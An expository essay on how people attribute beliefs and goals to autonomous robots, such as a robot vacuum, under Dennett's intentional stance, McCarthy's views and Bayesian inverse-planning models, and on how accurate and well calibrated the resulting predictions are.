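# How people attribute intentions to autonomous robots, and how well that predicts what a robot will do next

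## What it means to predict an agent's next action

People often predict what a robot will do next the way they predict what another person will do. They assume that it wants something and has certain beliefs, and they expect it to act accordingly. Philosophers have argued since the early 1970s about why this method works, and researchers in human–robot interaction have tried to find out whether people really use it on machines. There has been less research on how reliable the resulting predictions are.

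*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) uses a robot vacuum cleaner as an example throughout. The cleaner is crossing a living room when its battery light comes on, and it turns towards the kitchen, where its docking station is. Someone watching will probably expect it to drive to the station and recharge. If she remembers that she left a bin in front of the station, she will move it. She is then acting on a prediction of what the cleaner will do, and she could have reached that prediction in more than one way.

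### Three stances toward a vacuum cleaner

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three methods of prediction, which he called stances. He introduced them with a chess-playing computer, but they apply just as well to the robot cleaner.

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For the cleaner, she would need to know the charge left in the battery, the torque of the motors, the drag of the carpet and the state of every circuit between the sensors and the wheels. That would be enough in principle, but nobody could do the calculation in practice, and Dennett thought the same of his chess computer. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks. An owner who sees a knot of hair around one wheel can predict that the cleaner will stall or veer off, which she could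 not predict by assuming that the machine works properly.

An observer who takes the design stance makes that assumption and predicts a system from what its makers built it to do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The owner of the cleaner can predict its return to the station from one fact in the manual, that it goes back when its charge falls below a set level. An engineer who knows the navigation software can use that more detailed knowledge of the design to predict the route too. Both need some knowledge of the design, and both will be wrong if a part fails. Dennett remarked in 1971 that the best chess computers had already grown too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

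An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, and needs no wiring diagram or manual. She works out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings and what it can sense, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then expects the action that best serves that desire, given those beliefs. If a robot ought to believe that its battery is low and that the charging station is in the kitchen, and ought to want to recharge, she expects it to drive to the kitchen.

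For this method, the observer must instead have a fair idea of the system's goals, its constraints and the information it has, which Dennett expressly said includes misinformation. Suppose someone moved the docking station from the kitchen to the hall while the cleaner was under a bed. An observer who knows this, and knows that the cleaner cannot detect the move, should still expect it to head for the kitchen.

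Dennett called predictions of this sort "very precarious". The observer may misjudge the system's goals or what information it has. The goals and information may not determine a single best action, or the machine may be better than the observer at finding it. The design may also be flawed. If a software fault sends the cleaner under the sofa whenever sunlight strikes its sensor, the observer can't discover this by reasoning about the cleaner's goals.

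An observer can make these predictions without believing that the cleaner has a mind. Dennett argued in 1971 that we reach the same predictions whether we speak of a computer's beliefs and desires or of its stored information and goal specifications. He regarded the choice of stance as practical, though he thought the intentional stance was indispensable in some cases. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it. In the simple case of the cleaner, the owner who has read the manual and the visitor who thinks "it wants to recharge" expect the same thing, so a correct guess does not reveal which stance produced it.

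### Intentionality and autonomy

In Dennett's phrase, "intentional" refers to intentionality, the philosophical term for a mental state's being about something, rather than to doing something on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) gives the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains. The two meanings are easy to confuse in English, while German has separate words for them, *Intentionalität* for aboutness and *Absicht* for an intention.

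In psychology, "intentionality" usually refers to whether an act is done on purpose. People seem to share a firm idea of what this involves. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two replications of a 1997 experiment by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, one with 46 participants and one with 817. Participants largely agreed on how intentional various behaviours were, and giving some of them a definition of the word made no detectable difference.

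People can attribute intentionality to a robot in one of the two senses without the other. A visitor who says a robot cleaner "thinks the station is in the kitchen" attributes to it a state about the kitchen, which is intentionality in the philosophical sense. If the cleaner knocks over a vase on its way, she can still attribute that state to it without thinking it hit the vase on purpose.

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as a robot's ability to do the jobs it is meant for without a person stepping in, going by its own present state and what its sensors pick up, and the 2025 draft revision keeps that definition. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy and found that 238 used the word only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those, autonomy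 depended on how little a human operator takes part while the robot runs. In that ordinary sense, an autonomous robot selects its actions without step-by-step human command.

That sense leaves open whether the robot has a goal at all, and prediction depends heavily on this. Kim and colleagues describe a robot that wanders about at random. No operator steers it, but asking what it is trying to reach won't help an observer predict its movements. They also contrast a robot whose programmer specified every move in advance (forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre) with one whose programmer specified only a destination. Someone who has seen the script can predict each of the first robot's movements. If she knows the second robot's destination, she can predict where it should end up, but she must work out the route herself.

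### Explaining an act and predicting one

Suppose the onlooker had been reading and looked up only after the cleaner turned. She might ask why it turned or what it will do next. Explaining the turn and predicting the next action are different tasks, although they may seem like parts of the same skill.

An observer explaining why a robot cleaner turned toward the kitchen already knows the act and looks for beliefs and desires that would make it reasonable, such as a desire to recharge its low battery and a belief that there is a docking station in the kitchen. To predict the cleaner's next act, she must infer its beliefs and desires from other evidence, such as its purpose, sensors and history, and then work out what it would do. Datteri stresses this difference, and one of his examples shows how much easier explanation can be. If the cleaner turns *away* from the kitchen, the observer can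 still treat it as rational by adding a belief, such as that there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room. With enough freedom to add beliefs, she could explain nearly any movement after it happened, so such an explanation is poor evidence that she could have predicted the movement.

People can also predict behaviour they cannot explain. A child who has seen the robot cleaner go to the kitchen every evening can predict that it will go there tonight without any idea why. In *Knowing mental states*, Andrews (2003) argues against the common assumption that explaining and predicting behaviour are the same ability. If they were, she points out, anyone who predicted an act would already have an explanation of it. Researchers therefore cannot use even a fluent explanation of why a robot did something as a substitute for testing what a participant expects it to do.

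### Goal, act and timing

An observer who predicts "It will go and recharge" can be right about the robot's goal but wrong about which specific act comes next and when. The robot might pass the dining table on the left, pass it on the right, or finish the strip of carpet it has begun and then leave, and it might do any of these now or in two minutes.

In ordinary language, people distinguish wanting an outcome from intending an act. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, argue that people think a desire can be for anything, including world peace or someone else's victory, but an intention only for something the agent will do. In a sample of newspaper and magazine text, 98 percent of the things people intended, planned or decided concerned the agent, compared with 63 percent of the things they wanted, wished or hoped for. When students filled in the missing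 verb in "I am serious: I ___ to be back by midnight!", 82 percent chose an intention verb such as "intend" or "plan". Only 6 percent did when the sentence became "I ___ you to be back by midnight!"

On this account, an intention comes directly before the act. A desire comes earlier, because the agent still has to weigh it against other desires and find a feasible way to satisfy it. Malle and Knobe therefore regard intentions as the better guide to what someone will do. For the cleaner, "it wants to recharge" is a weaker basis for prediction than "it is going to drive round the left side of the table". If both ways round are equally short, an observer cannot use rationality to choose between them and, with no other information, can only guess.

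The remaining distinction is between an act and its timing, and roboticists have terms for it. The ISO draft defines a path as a route through an ordered set of positions and orientations, and a trajectory as a path in time. Two robot cleaners can follow the same path on different trajectories if one pauses for half a minute in the doorway. The pause matters much more to someone carrying a tray through the door than to someone on the sofa.

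### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is how often predictions come true. Confidence is how sure the predictor is beforehand. Calibration is how closely the two match. When someone is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the predictions they make with 70 percent confidence come true.

An invented example shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Three housemates each predict, on 100 separate occasions, whether the cleaner will go straight to its station once the light comes on or do something else first. Each time, they write down how sure they are.

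| Housemate | Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| Ben | 95% | 100 | 70 |
| Clara, on familiar evenings | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Clara, after someone has moved the furniture | 50% | 50 | 25 |

All three are right 70 times out of 100. Anna is well calibrated. Ben is overconfident. He expects to be wrong 5 times and is wrong 30 times, so he will leave the bin where it is, or step into the cleaner's way, more often than he should. Clara is as well calibrated as Anna, but her predictions are more useful because her confidence drops when she has little evidence, so she can tell when to get up and look.

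The same person may also be well calibrated about some predictions and badly calibrated about others. Ben's 95 percent confidence might be justified if he is predicting only that the cleaner will reach the station some time that evening, but it isn't justified for the route or the minute of arrival.

### Who relies on such predictions

A household user mostly needs to know the robot's goal, and a wrong prediction usually does little harm. Datteri mentions a more serious domestic case, deciding whether to put an assistive robot in an elderly aunt's flat. That decision requires predicting how the robot will behave over months, including whether it might harm the aunt.

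A pedestrian with a driverless car approaching hardly needs to know the car's goal. She needs to know whether it will stop at this crossing, and soon enough to get out of the way. Someone who works beside a robot arm needs to predict both what the arm will do and when. ISO notes that when an arm passes close to certain configurations, which engineers call singularities, its joints can move at high speeds that an operator may not expect. An operator who knows which part the arm is about to fetch may still have her hand where the arm could hit it.

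### The views in dispute

There are three competing accounts of what people are doing when they say that a robot "wants" something. Dennett argues that treating a complex system, whether a machine or a person, as a rational agent is often the best available way to predict it. Critics, including the philosopher Stephen Stich, reply that people do not in fact predict by assuming rationality. Datteri takes no side, but argues that attributing mental states, such as beliefs and desires, does not entail attributing rationality. An observer can think a robot cleaner wants to recharge and still expect it to do something foolish. The third account is that people treat robots as characters rather than as minds. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) includes a comparison that helps explain this, although it serves a different purpose there. Viewers readily say that Donald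 Duck is angry with the chipmunks who steal his popcorn, even though they know he has no mental states.

Thellman and Ziemke separate four questions that researchers had tended to conflate: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people attribute to them, and whether attributing those states helps people predict what a robot will do. In 2019 they judged the last question largely unassessed. Answering it requires comparing people's recorded predictions with what the robot then did, because knowing whether a robot has a mind would not show whether attributing mental states to it improves predictions.

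The accounts differ most clearly when a robot has odd habits. Suppose the cleaner, on its way to recharge, has several times turned a full circle in the kitchen doorway and stopped. An observer who assumes it is rational should expect it to drive on to the station, while one who has simply learned its regularities should expect the circle and the stop, even if she also says that it wants to recharge. It is an open question whether someone who treats the cleaner as a character is making a prediction she would bet on when she says "it wants to go to the kitchen".

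## The case for treating a robot as a rational agent

Dennett argues that asking what a rational agent would do often yields predictions that people can't get in any other practical way. Applying this method to a robot may seem odd to an owner who has watched her robot cleaner circle in the kitchen doorway several times.

### Dennett's procedure

An observer who takes the intentional stance works out what a system ought to believe and want, then expects it to do whatever best serves those desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives rules for each step.

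Choosing which beliefs to attribute takes most of the effort. Dennett's rule is to assume the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. If the cleaner has worked around the dining table for a year, the observer should assume it knows where the table legs are. She shouldn't assume it knows the colour of the tablecloth, which makes no difference to its cleaning, or that someone put a bin behind a closed door a minute ago.

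Dennett admits that this rule ascribes slightly too much, because agents forget things, and that it leaves out false beliefs. To ascribe a false belief, an observer has to explain how the agent came to hold it, and most of that explanation will consist of true beliefs. One of his examples is a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a bar stool, but who has true beliefs that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. For the cleaner, the explanation might be that it mapped the flat correctly in March and its owner moved the station in April.

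The rule for desires is similar. Observers first credit people with basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then with a desire for whatever they believe will best achieve them. A robot's purpose has to take the place of the basic desires. Observers should therefore credit a cleaning robot with "wanting" clean floors, and a charged battery as a means to them.

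Finally, the observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate as the evidence requires. She doesn't need to suppose that it draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, only the ones that matter to its present situation. What else "rational" should cover is vague, and critics have emphasized this. Dennett writes in *Intentional Systems* that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent didn't see or hear something, or that it weighs its goals differently, and question its rationality only after that. This is often sensible, but an observer who always explains failures by a missing belief will never discover that the method doesn't suit the machine.

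Dennett says that treating people as rational agents can support confident predictions about their behavior, but can't predict details such as exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, or the exact words of a politician's speech. We could still predict with confidence that the trader will stay out of utilities that day, or that the politician will back the unions even though his party opposes them. In the same way, the approach is better for predicting that a robot cleaner will dock soon than that it will pass the table on the left.

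### The chess computer

Dennett's main example of a machine that people can predict this way is the chess-playing computer. Its opponent can predict its reply by asking which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the position) and its information. She could not work out the reply from its program or circuits during a game.

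That information can include facts about her. If she thinks the computer has registered that she can't see four moves ahead, or that she is too eager to trade knights and bishops, she should expect it to play differently than it would against a stronger player.

Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical chess position are reasonable. If there are thirty legal moves, an opponent who knows only the rules has a one in thirty chance of guessing the next one, while an opponent who can pick out the six reasonable moves has about a one in six chance. She will still be wrong most of the time, but six moves are few enough for her to prepare a reply to each.

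The method is limited when the machine plays much better than the observer, because she can't work out the best move herself. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that human players would hardly ever have chosen. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Someone who assumed that AlphaGo was rational and wanted to win could have predicted the result with some confidence, but probably not that move.

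### A Martian who needs only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that if people take the intentional stance only because the physics is too hard for them, the beliefs they ascribe may reflect nothing more than their own limits. He imagined Martians, far more intelligent than humans, who could predict everything people do from the movements of subatomic particles. These Martians would see people as an engineer sees a simple thermostat, and would not need to mention beliefs or desires.

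Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with different finger movements and words, and the market would have responded in the same way. Someone who doesn't see that all these physical events count as the same order has missed a pattern in the world.

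He then imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the human knew nothing about the intersection.

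Her prediction holds even though she doesn't know what happened on the road, because the driver would have adjusted to almost anything. Similarly, a visitor can predict that the cleaner will reach its station without knowing about a dropped shoe or a chair in the way, as long as the cleaner can steer around the shoe or take the other side of the table. If the cleaner stops at the first obstacle, an obstacle the visitor doesn't know about can make her prediction wrong.

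Dennett also concludes that being a true believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but the predictions don't depend on it. They depend on his point, in the same essay, that although anyone can take the intentional stance toward anything, how well it works is an objective fact. The Martian story makes it plausible that the pattern exists in human affairs, but we have to test a particular robot to find out whether it shows the pattern too.

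### Why ascribe beliefs to a machine at all?

The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar view on practical grounds in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Such ascriptions are easiest to justify for machines whose structure is known, such as thermostats, but most useful for machines whose structure is mostly unknown.

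McCarthy argued that even someone with a complete listing of a program has reasons to talk about its beliefs. She usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs may also let her reach general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would give her, and compare two programs written quite differently. The designer probably had similar beliefs and goals in mind for the program, so she may find a fault faster by looking for a false belief.

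McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. The paper doesn't give it any belief about whether the heating is on. McCarthy granted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he used the example because it shows clearly what ascribing them involves.

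The heating in his own house gave him a better argument for them. One day it was too hot upstairs because a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", since a valve was stuck. The cause could have been that the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" the rooms were cold, or that the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" the water was cold. Each explanation calls for a different repair and leads to a different prediction about what will happen if someone turns the dial.

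McCarthy develops the point for general readers in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), where he states the principle of rationality as "It will do what it thinks will achieve its goals." He quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if the owner puts the control on a radiator, it will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold. An owner can correctly predict a cold bed by ascribing this false belief to the control, without knowing anything about the circuit.

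He also imagines a climate controller that stores each family member's preferences and adjusts the room to whoever is in it. A grandson who finds the room too hot might suppose that the controller ranks Grandpa above him, that it has mistaken him for Grandpa, that it has forgotten what he likes, or that a valve is stuck. The grandson can test some of these explanations without opening the case. If he tells the controller that Grandpa is out and the room cools down, he can rule out a stuck valve.

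McCarthy thought that even perfect knowledge of physics might not remove the need to reason about beliefs and purposes. He considered robots built inside Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. These robots could know all the laws of their world and its complete starting state, but their simulations of it would always run more slowly than the world itself. He therefore claimed that a successful robot would have to predict the others by ascribing purposes and beliefs to them, though he admitted that he had no idea how to prove it. Unlike Dennett's Martians, these robots can't compute the future in time, even though they know the physics. People who deal with robots can't either, and they also lack such complete knowledge.

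A stronger practical argument is that people without technical training have no other workable way to deal with complex artificial agents in daily life. They can't work out from the software what the machine will do, and they wouldn't have time to try. On this argument, it doesn't matter whether the machine really has intentions, as long as users know that it is a machine and can switch to a mechanical explanation when it behaves irrationally. The claim is too strong for a robot cleaner, because a child can predict its evening trip to the kitchen from its routine alone, and an owner can read in the manual that it returns when its charge is low. The argument is more convincing for a robot that does many different things in changing surroundings, where users may have no routine to rely on or short rule to look up.

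All of these arguments are subject to McCarthy's warning that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something. He therefore advised ascribing mental qualities one at a time, and only where the particular machine warrants it. For example, deciding that a cleaning robot "knows" where its charging station is does not justify assuming that it also knows there is a child on the floor.

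### Inferring a goal from past acts

Dennett's procedure starts from what a system ought to want. Often an observer doesn't know that, and has to work it out from what the system has done. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this into a calculation, and presented it as a formal version of ideas such as Dennett's. Planning runs from a goal to the acts that would achieve it, and inverse planning runs from the acts back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

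P(goal | acts) ∝ P(acts | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the observer thought each goal was before she saw the agent act. The term before it is how likely the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. She multiplies the two for each goal she is considering, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

The model needs a rule for how agents choose in order to calculate how likely an act is. Baker and colleagues used agents moving through simple mazes. Each move carried a small penalty until the agent reached its goal, so a rational agent would take the shortest route. Their model allows for agents that sometimes take other routes. The probability of an act rises with its expected value, and a parameter, β, sets how steeply it rises.

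Suppose one way to the station is 4 metres long and another is 6, and each metre has a cost of 1. With β at 0 the agent chooses at random. With β at 0.5 it takes the shorter way about 73 percent of the time, and with β at 2 about 98 percent. (These figures and those for the cleaner below are illustrative.)

An observer who has inferred a robot's goal can use it to predict actions she has never seen. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used their model both to infer an agent's goal and to predict what the agent would do in new situations or under changed constraints. Suppose someone puts a sofa across a robot cleaner's usual path. An observer who has learned only that path has no basis for a prediction, but one who has inferred that the cleaner is heading for its docking station can expect it to take the shortest remaining route.

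Suppose the observer can't see the cleaner's battery light. She gives a probability of 0.5 each to the cleaner being about to recharge and being about to clean the kitchen. Then the cleaner turns toward the kitchen. She thinks it would do that with probability 0.9 if it were going to recharge, and 0.3 if it were going to clean, since there are other rooms to clean.

- Recharge: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Clean: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

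The total is 0.60, so the probability of "recharge" rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and that of "clean" falls to 0.25.

Next she predicts whether the cleaner will dock at the station in the kitchen. She puts the probability at 0.95 if its goal is to recharge and 0.05 if its goal is to clean. She doesn't simply pick the likelier goal, which would give her 0.95. She averages over both goals:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725

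So far she has assumed that the cleaner's map is correct. Suppose instead that the map wrongly puts the station in the hall, on the far side of the kitchen. A cleaner that wants to recharge will still turn toward the kitchen to reach the hall, so her probability for that goal remains 0.75. But it will probably drive straight past the real station. If it has only a 0.05 chance of docking there under either goal, the correct forecast is 0.05. Over forty such evenings, it would dock about twice, compared with the 29 times she would expect.

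She can guard against this by treating the map as uncertain too. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.8 to the map's being right, and the turn is equally likely with either map. There are now three cases:

| Goal and map | Probability after the turn | Chance of docking | Contribution to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, map right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.5700 |
| Recharge, map wrong | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
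| Clean, either map | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

The forecast falls to 0.59. If the cleaner then drives past the station, she can apply Bayes' rule again. "Clean" rises to about 0.58, "recharge with a wrong map" to about 0.35, and "recharge with a right map" drops to about 0.07. Her best guess is now that the cleaner never wanted to recharge, although in this example it did. One failed prediction doesn't tell her whether she was wrong about the cleaner's goal or about its belief.

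The 2009 model couldn't represent an agent with a wrong map, because it assumed that agents see all of their surroundings and have true beliefs about them. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Their equation has separate terms for what the agent can see in its situation, how this changes its earlier beliefs, and how it acts on its new beliefs and its desires.

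They tested the model with animations of a hungry student and two parking spots for food trucks. In one, the student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had probably believed that the Mexican truck was in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model's inferences were similar, while a version that allowed agents only true beliefs couldn't reproduce these joint judgements of belief and desire.

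That is good evidence that people can reason in roughly this way about a simple animated figure. But the test was how closely the model matched the participants' judgements, so it doesn't show that people who reason this way about a real robot will correctly predict what it does next.

### Four sources of error

Written out in full, the observer's forecast is a sum over every combination of goal and belief that she considers:

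P(next act | past acts) = Σ P(next act | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief | past acts)

It can go wrong in four places, most of which correspond to something in Dennett's own list of reasons why such predictions are precarious.

**Wrong goal.** The observer may give the robot's real goal too low a probability or leave it out. Suppose the cleaner turned toward the kitchen to empty its dust into a bin there, but she doesn't know it can do this. She has in effect given that goal a probability of 0, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability and any multiple of 0 is 0. She will keep dividing her confidence between recharging and cleaning.

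**Wrong belief.** She may be right about the robot's goal but wrong about what it believes, as with the map. She may be mistaken about what the robot perceives or about what it has stored, such as the position of a station that someone has since moved.

An observer may be right about a robot's goal and beliefs and still predict the wrong act, because she is wrong about how it chooses. If a robot cleaner can take a 4-metre or a 6-metre route to its station, an observer who sets the rationality parameter β at 2 will be 98 percent sure that it will take the 4-metre route. But if its makers programmed it to follow the walls, it will take the 6-metre route every time. Design flaws can cause the same kind of error, since the observer assumes the robot is well designed.

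**Misplaced confidence.** Each of the other errors can make her too confident, but she can also be too confident without making any of them. Suppose she sees the cleaner begin its turn and then sees it finish, and counts these as two independent pieces of evidence. She raises her probability of "recharge" to 0.90 and her forecast to 0.86, although she has seen only one turn. Her best guess doesn't change, but she is less well calibrated, and she may step into the cleaner's path when she would have waited at 0.725.

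If the cleaner breaks down, for example because hair jams a wheel, the observer may still be right about what it will attempt and wrong only about what happens, as McCarthy would have been about the stuck valve. To predict the breakdown, she would have to take the physical stance.

Telling the four apart is useful because each has a different remedy. Learning what else the cleaner can do helps with a wrong goal but not with a wrong map. Watching its route on several evenings may reveal the rule about walls. To find out whether her confidence is misplaced, she has to write down her forecasts and count how many come true.

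### Does the method fit everything?

If a correct prediction is enough to make something a rational agent, then everything is one, because an observer can choose whatever beliefs and desires fit its behaviour. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. An observer could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

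He replies that attributing "beliefs" to the lectern didn't help anyone predict what it would do. The audience already knew that it would stay where it was, and he had chosen the belief and the desire to fit. With people, animals and some computers, the method gives predictions that the observer didn't already have. McCarthy's criteria lead to the same result. He preferred the ascription that accounts for a system's behaviour with the fewest beliefs, and a stone needs none because it doesn't change or do anything.

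The reply works for the lectern example, but it also implies a test that some robots will fail. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a robot has to improve on the simplest alternative the observer has. If she knows from the manual that the cleaning robot returns to its station when its charge is low, she usually gains little by adding that it wants to recharge.

She gains more in the earlier case, where someone moved the station to the hall and the cleaner couldn't detect it. Going by the rule in the manual, she would look for the cleaner in the hall, but if she asked where it "thinks" the station is, she would look in the kitchen and find it. An engineer who knows the navigation software would also look in the kitchen, but most owners don't know the software.

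### Familiar evenings and new ones

In discussions of the risks of advanced AI, some people accept that "agent" just means a system that is reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Another objection raised there is that this reliability has been shown only in the circumstances observed so far, and gives no reason to expect the same in very different ones. Anyone who predicts that a system will pursue its goal in a new setting still has to explain why the pattern should continue there.

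Suppose an observer considers two accounts of the cleaner. In the first, it looks for its station wherever that may be, and in the second, it drives to a fixed spot in the kitchen. She starts by giving each account a probability of 0.5. The station has always stood on that spot, so both accounts give a probability of 0.95 that the cleaner will go there on any evening. After a hundred evenings, she has an excellent record of predictions, but each account still has a probability of 0.5 because everything she saw was equally likely under both.

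Then she moves the station to the bedroom. The first account now gives a probability of 0.95 that the cleaner will go to the bedroom, and the second gives 0.05. Her forecast should be 0.5, despite the hundred successes. If she relies on that record and says 0.95, she makes the error of misplaced confidence.

Defenders of the intentional stance can reply that "reliably predictable" should include circumstances nobody has observed yet. An account of the cleaner's goal would then count as good only if it also held in the bedroom. This standard is reasonable, but to judge in advance whether an account meets it, the observer needs further assumptions about how the machine works inside, as defenders who make this reply accept.

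Dennett's account of when the method should work supports the objection more than it answers it. In *Intentional Systems*, he imagines creatures on a distant planet and argues that natural selection would give us a reason to treat them as rational. But he expects only that they will respond well to "at least some of the more common event-types" in their environment. A robot's makers take the place of natural selection, and they too will have prepared it better for common events than for rare ones.

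*True Believers* compares a simple thermostat with a system that has many senses and many ways to act. Someone could connect the thermostat to a water tank, and it would not register the difference. A richer system would detect a change in its surroundings and adjust. So before trusting a prediction about the bedroom, the observer should ask whether the cleaning robot can detect its station from a distance and whether it can change its route when it does. Those are questions about design, which she had hoped to avoid by taking the intentional stance.

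She can also test the cleaner by moving the station to the bedroom. If the cleaner goes there, her probability that it looks for its station rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and her probability that it will find the station in yet another room should then be about 0.9. She will have learned more about how it behaves in new situations from that one evening than from the previous hundred.

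## The objection that people do not predict by assuming rationality

An owner who moves a robot cleaner's docking station to see where the robot goes is learning its habits without needing to assume that it is rational. Some philosophers and psychologists think that people often predict one another in much the same way. If so, people could use Dennett's method of predicting behavior by assuming rationality, but often don't.

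### From beliefs and desires to a forecast

Suppose a visitor is certain that the robot cleaner wants to recharge and that it believes its station is in the kitchen. Datteri points out that the visitor still can't predict what it will do without an assumption about how its beliefs and desires affect its behavior. Dennett assumes that it will do whatever is most rational given those beliefs and desires. Datteri calls this assumption (A).

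An observer who relies on (A) needs to know what "rational" means, but Dennett declines to define it. "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say," he wrote. He said only what it doesn't require, such as perfect consistency, and didn't adopt decision theory, in which an agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a value and picks the action with the highest expected value. Datteri argues that even decision theory wouldn't produce a precise forecast unless the observer also specified which actions the agent is choosing among and how to value their outcomes. One visitor may expect a rational cleaner to leave for its station at once, while another may expect it to finish its strip of carpet first. Baker and colleagues' inverse-planning model gave exact probabilities only because they had set a penalty for each move and a value for β.

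Other assumptions could link the same beliefs and desires to behaviour. An observer might assume that the system does the least rational thing (B). Or she might assume a law, labelled (D) by Datteri, that if the system wants to recharge and believes the station is in room X, it turns towards room X. The table applies these assumptions to the cleaner and adds a case in which someone has shut the kitchen door.

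| Assumption | Forecast with the door open | Forecast if the cleaner has registered that the door is shut |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Most rational act | Goes to the kitchen | Looks for another way in, or stops to save charge |
| (B) Least rational act | Goes away from the kitchen | Perhaps pushes at the door until its battery is flat |
| (D) Turns towards the room where it believes the station is | Turns towards the kitchen | Turns towards the kitchen |

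An observer who assumes (A) and one who assumes (D) expect the same thing when the door is open, but different things when it is shut. An observer who relies on laws can also add new ones, such as a law to cover the cleaner's habit of circling in the kitchen doorway.

Some laws concern how a system forms beliefs. One of Datteri's examples is a textbook fallacy, in which the system believes "if a, then b", comes to believe b, and concludes a. Suppose the cleaner has stored the rule that if its station is near, its sensor will pick up an infrared signal. Whenever it picks up infrared, it concludes that the station is near. An observer who knows this will expect it to drive towards a patch of strong sunlight, which contains infrared, while an observer who assumes it reasons well won't. A defender of Dennett could reply that the inference is reasonable because the signal is fairly good evidence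 of the station, but they would be saying this only after learning how the cleaner reasons.

Because (D) describes sensible behaviour, someone might object that anyone who uses it is assuming rationality without noticing. Datteri replies that the observer does not use the idea of rationality to make the forecast. An observer who thought it foolish of the cleaner to turn towards its station would still expect the turn. This reply is convincing when the observer already has a law. But unlike a law, (A) can be applied to situations she has never seen, such as a sofa across the cleaner's usual path.

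Relying on (D) fits none of Dennett's stances. It doesn't assume rationality, as the intentional stance does, or use physics, as the physical stance does, and it involves beliefs and desires, which the design stance does not. Datteri therefore proposes a "mentalistic design stance", in which the observer attributes beliefs and goals to a machine but expects them to interact mechanically. For example, to predict a cold bed, the owner of McCarthy's electric blanket needs to know that the control "thinks" the room is hot and that it reduces the heat whenever it "thinks" so, but not whether reducing the heat is wise.

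Datteri thinks ordinary people may well see robots this way, but that experiments are needed to find out. The usual questionnaires on the intentional stance aren't enough, because they measure whether people describe a robot in mental terms, not how people think its mental states lead to action.

### Rationality without beliefs or desires

An observer can also do the reverse and treat a system as rational without attributing mental states to it. In 1991 the psychologist John Anderson set out a method for this, called rational analysis. As Datteri describes it, the researcher first specifies the system's goal. She then models its surroundings, including only the features the system can access, and makes minimal assumptions about its computing limits. From these she works out the best possible behaviour, compares it with the evidence, and revises the model if necessary. A goal in this sense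 doesn't have to be a desire, so a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range whether or not it wants anything.

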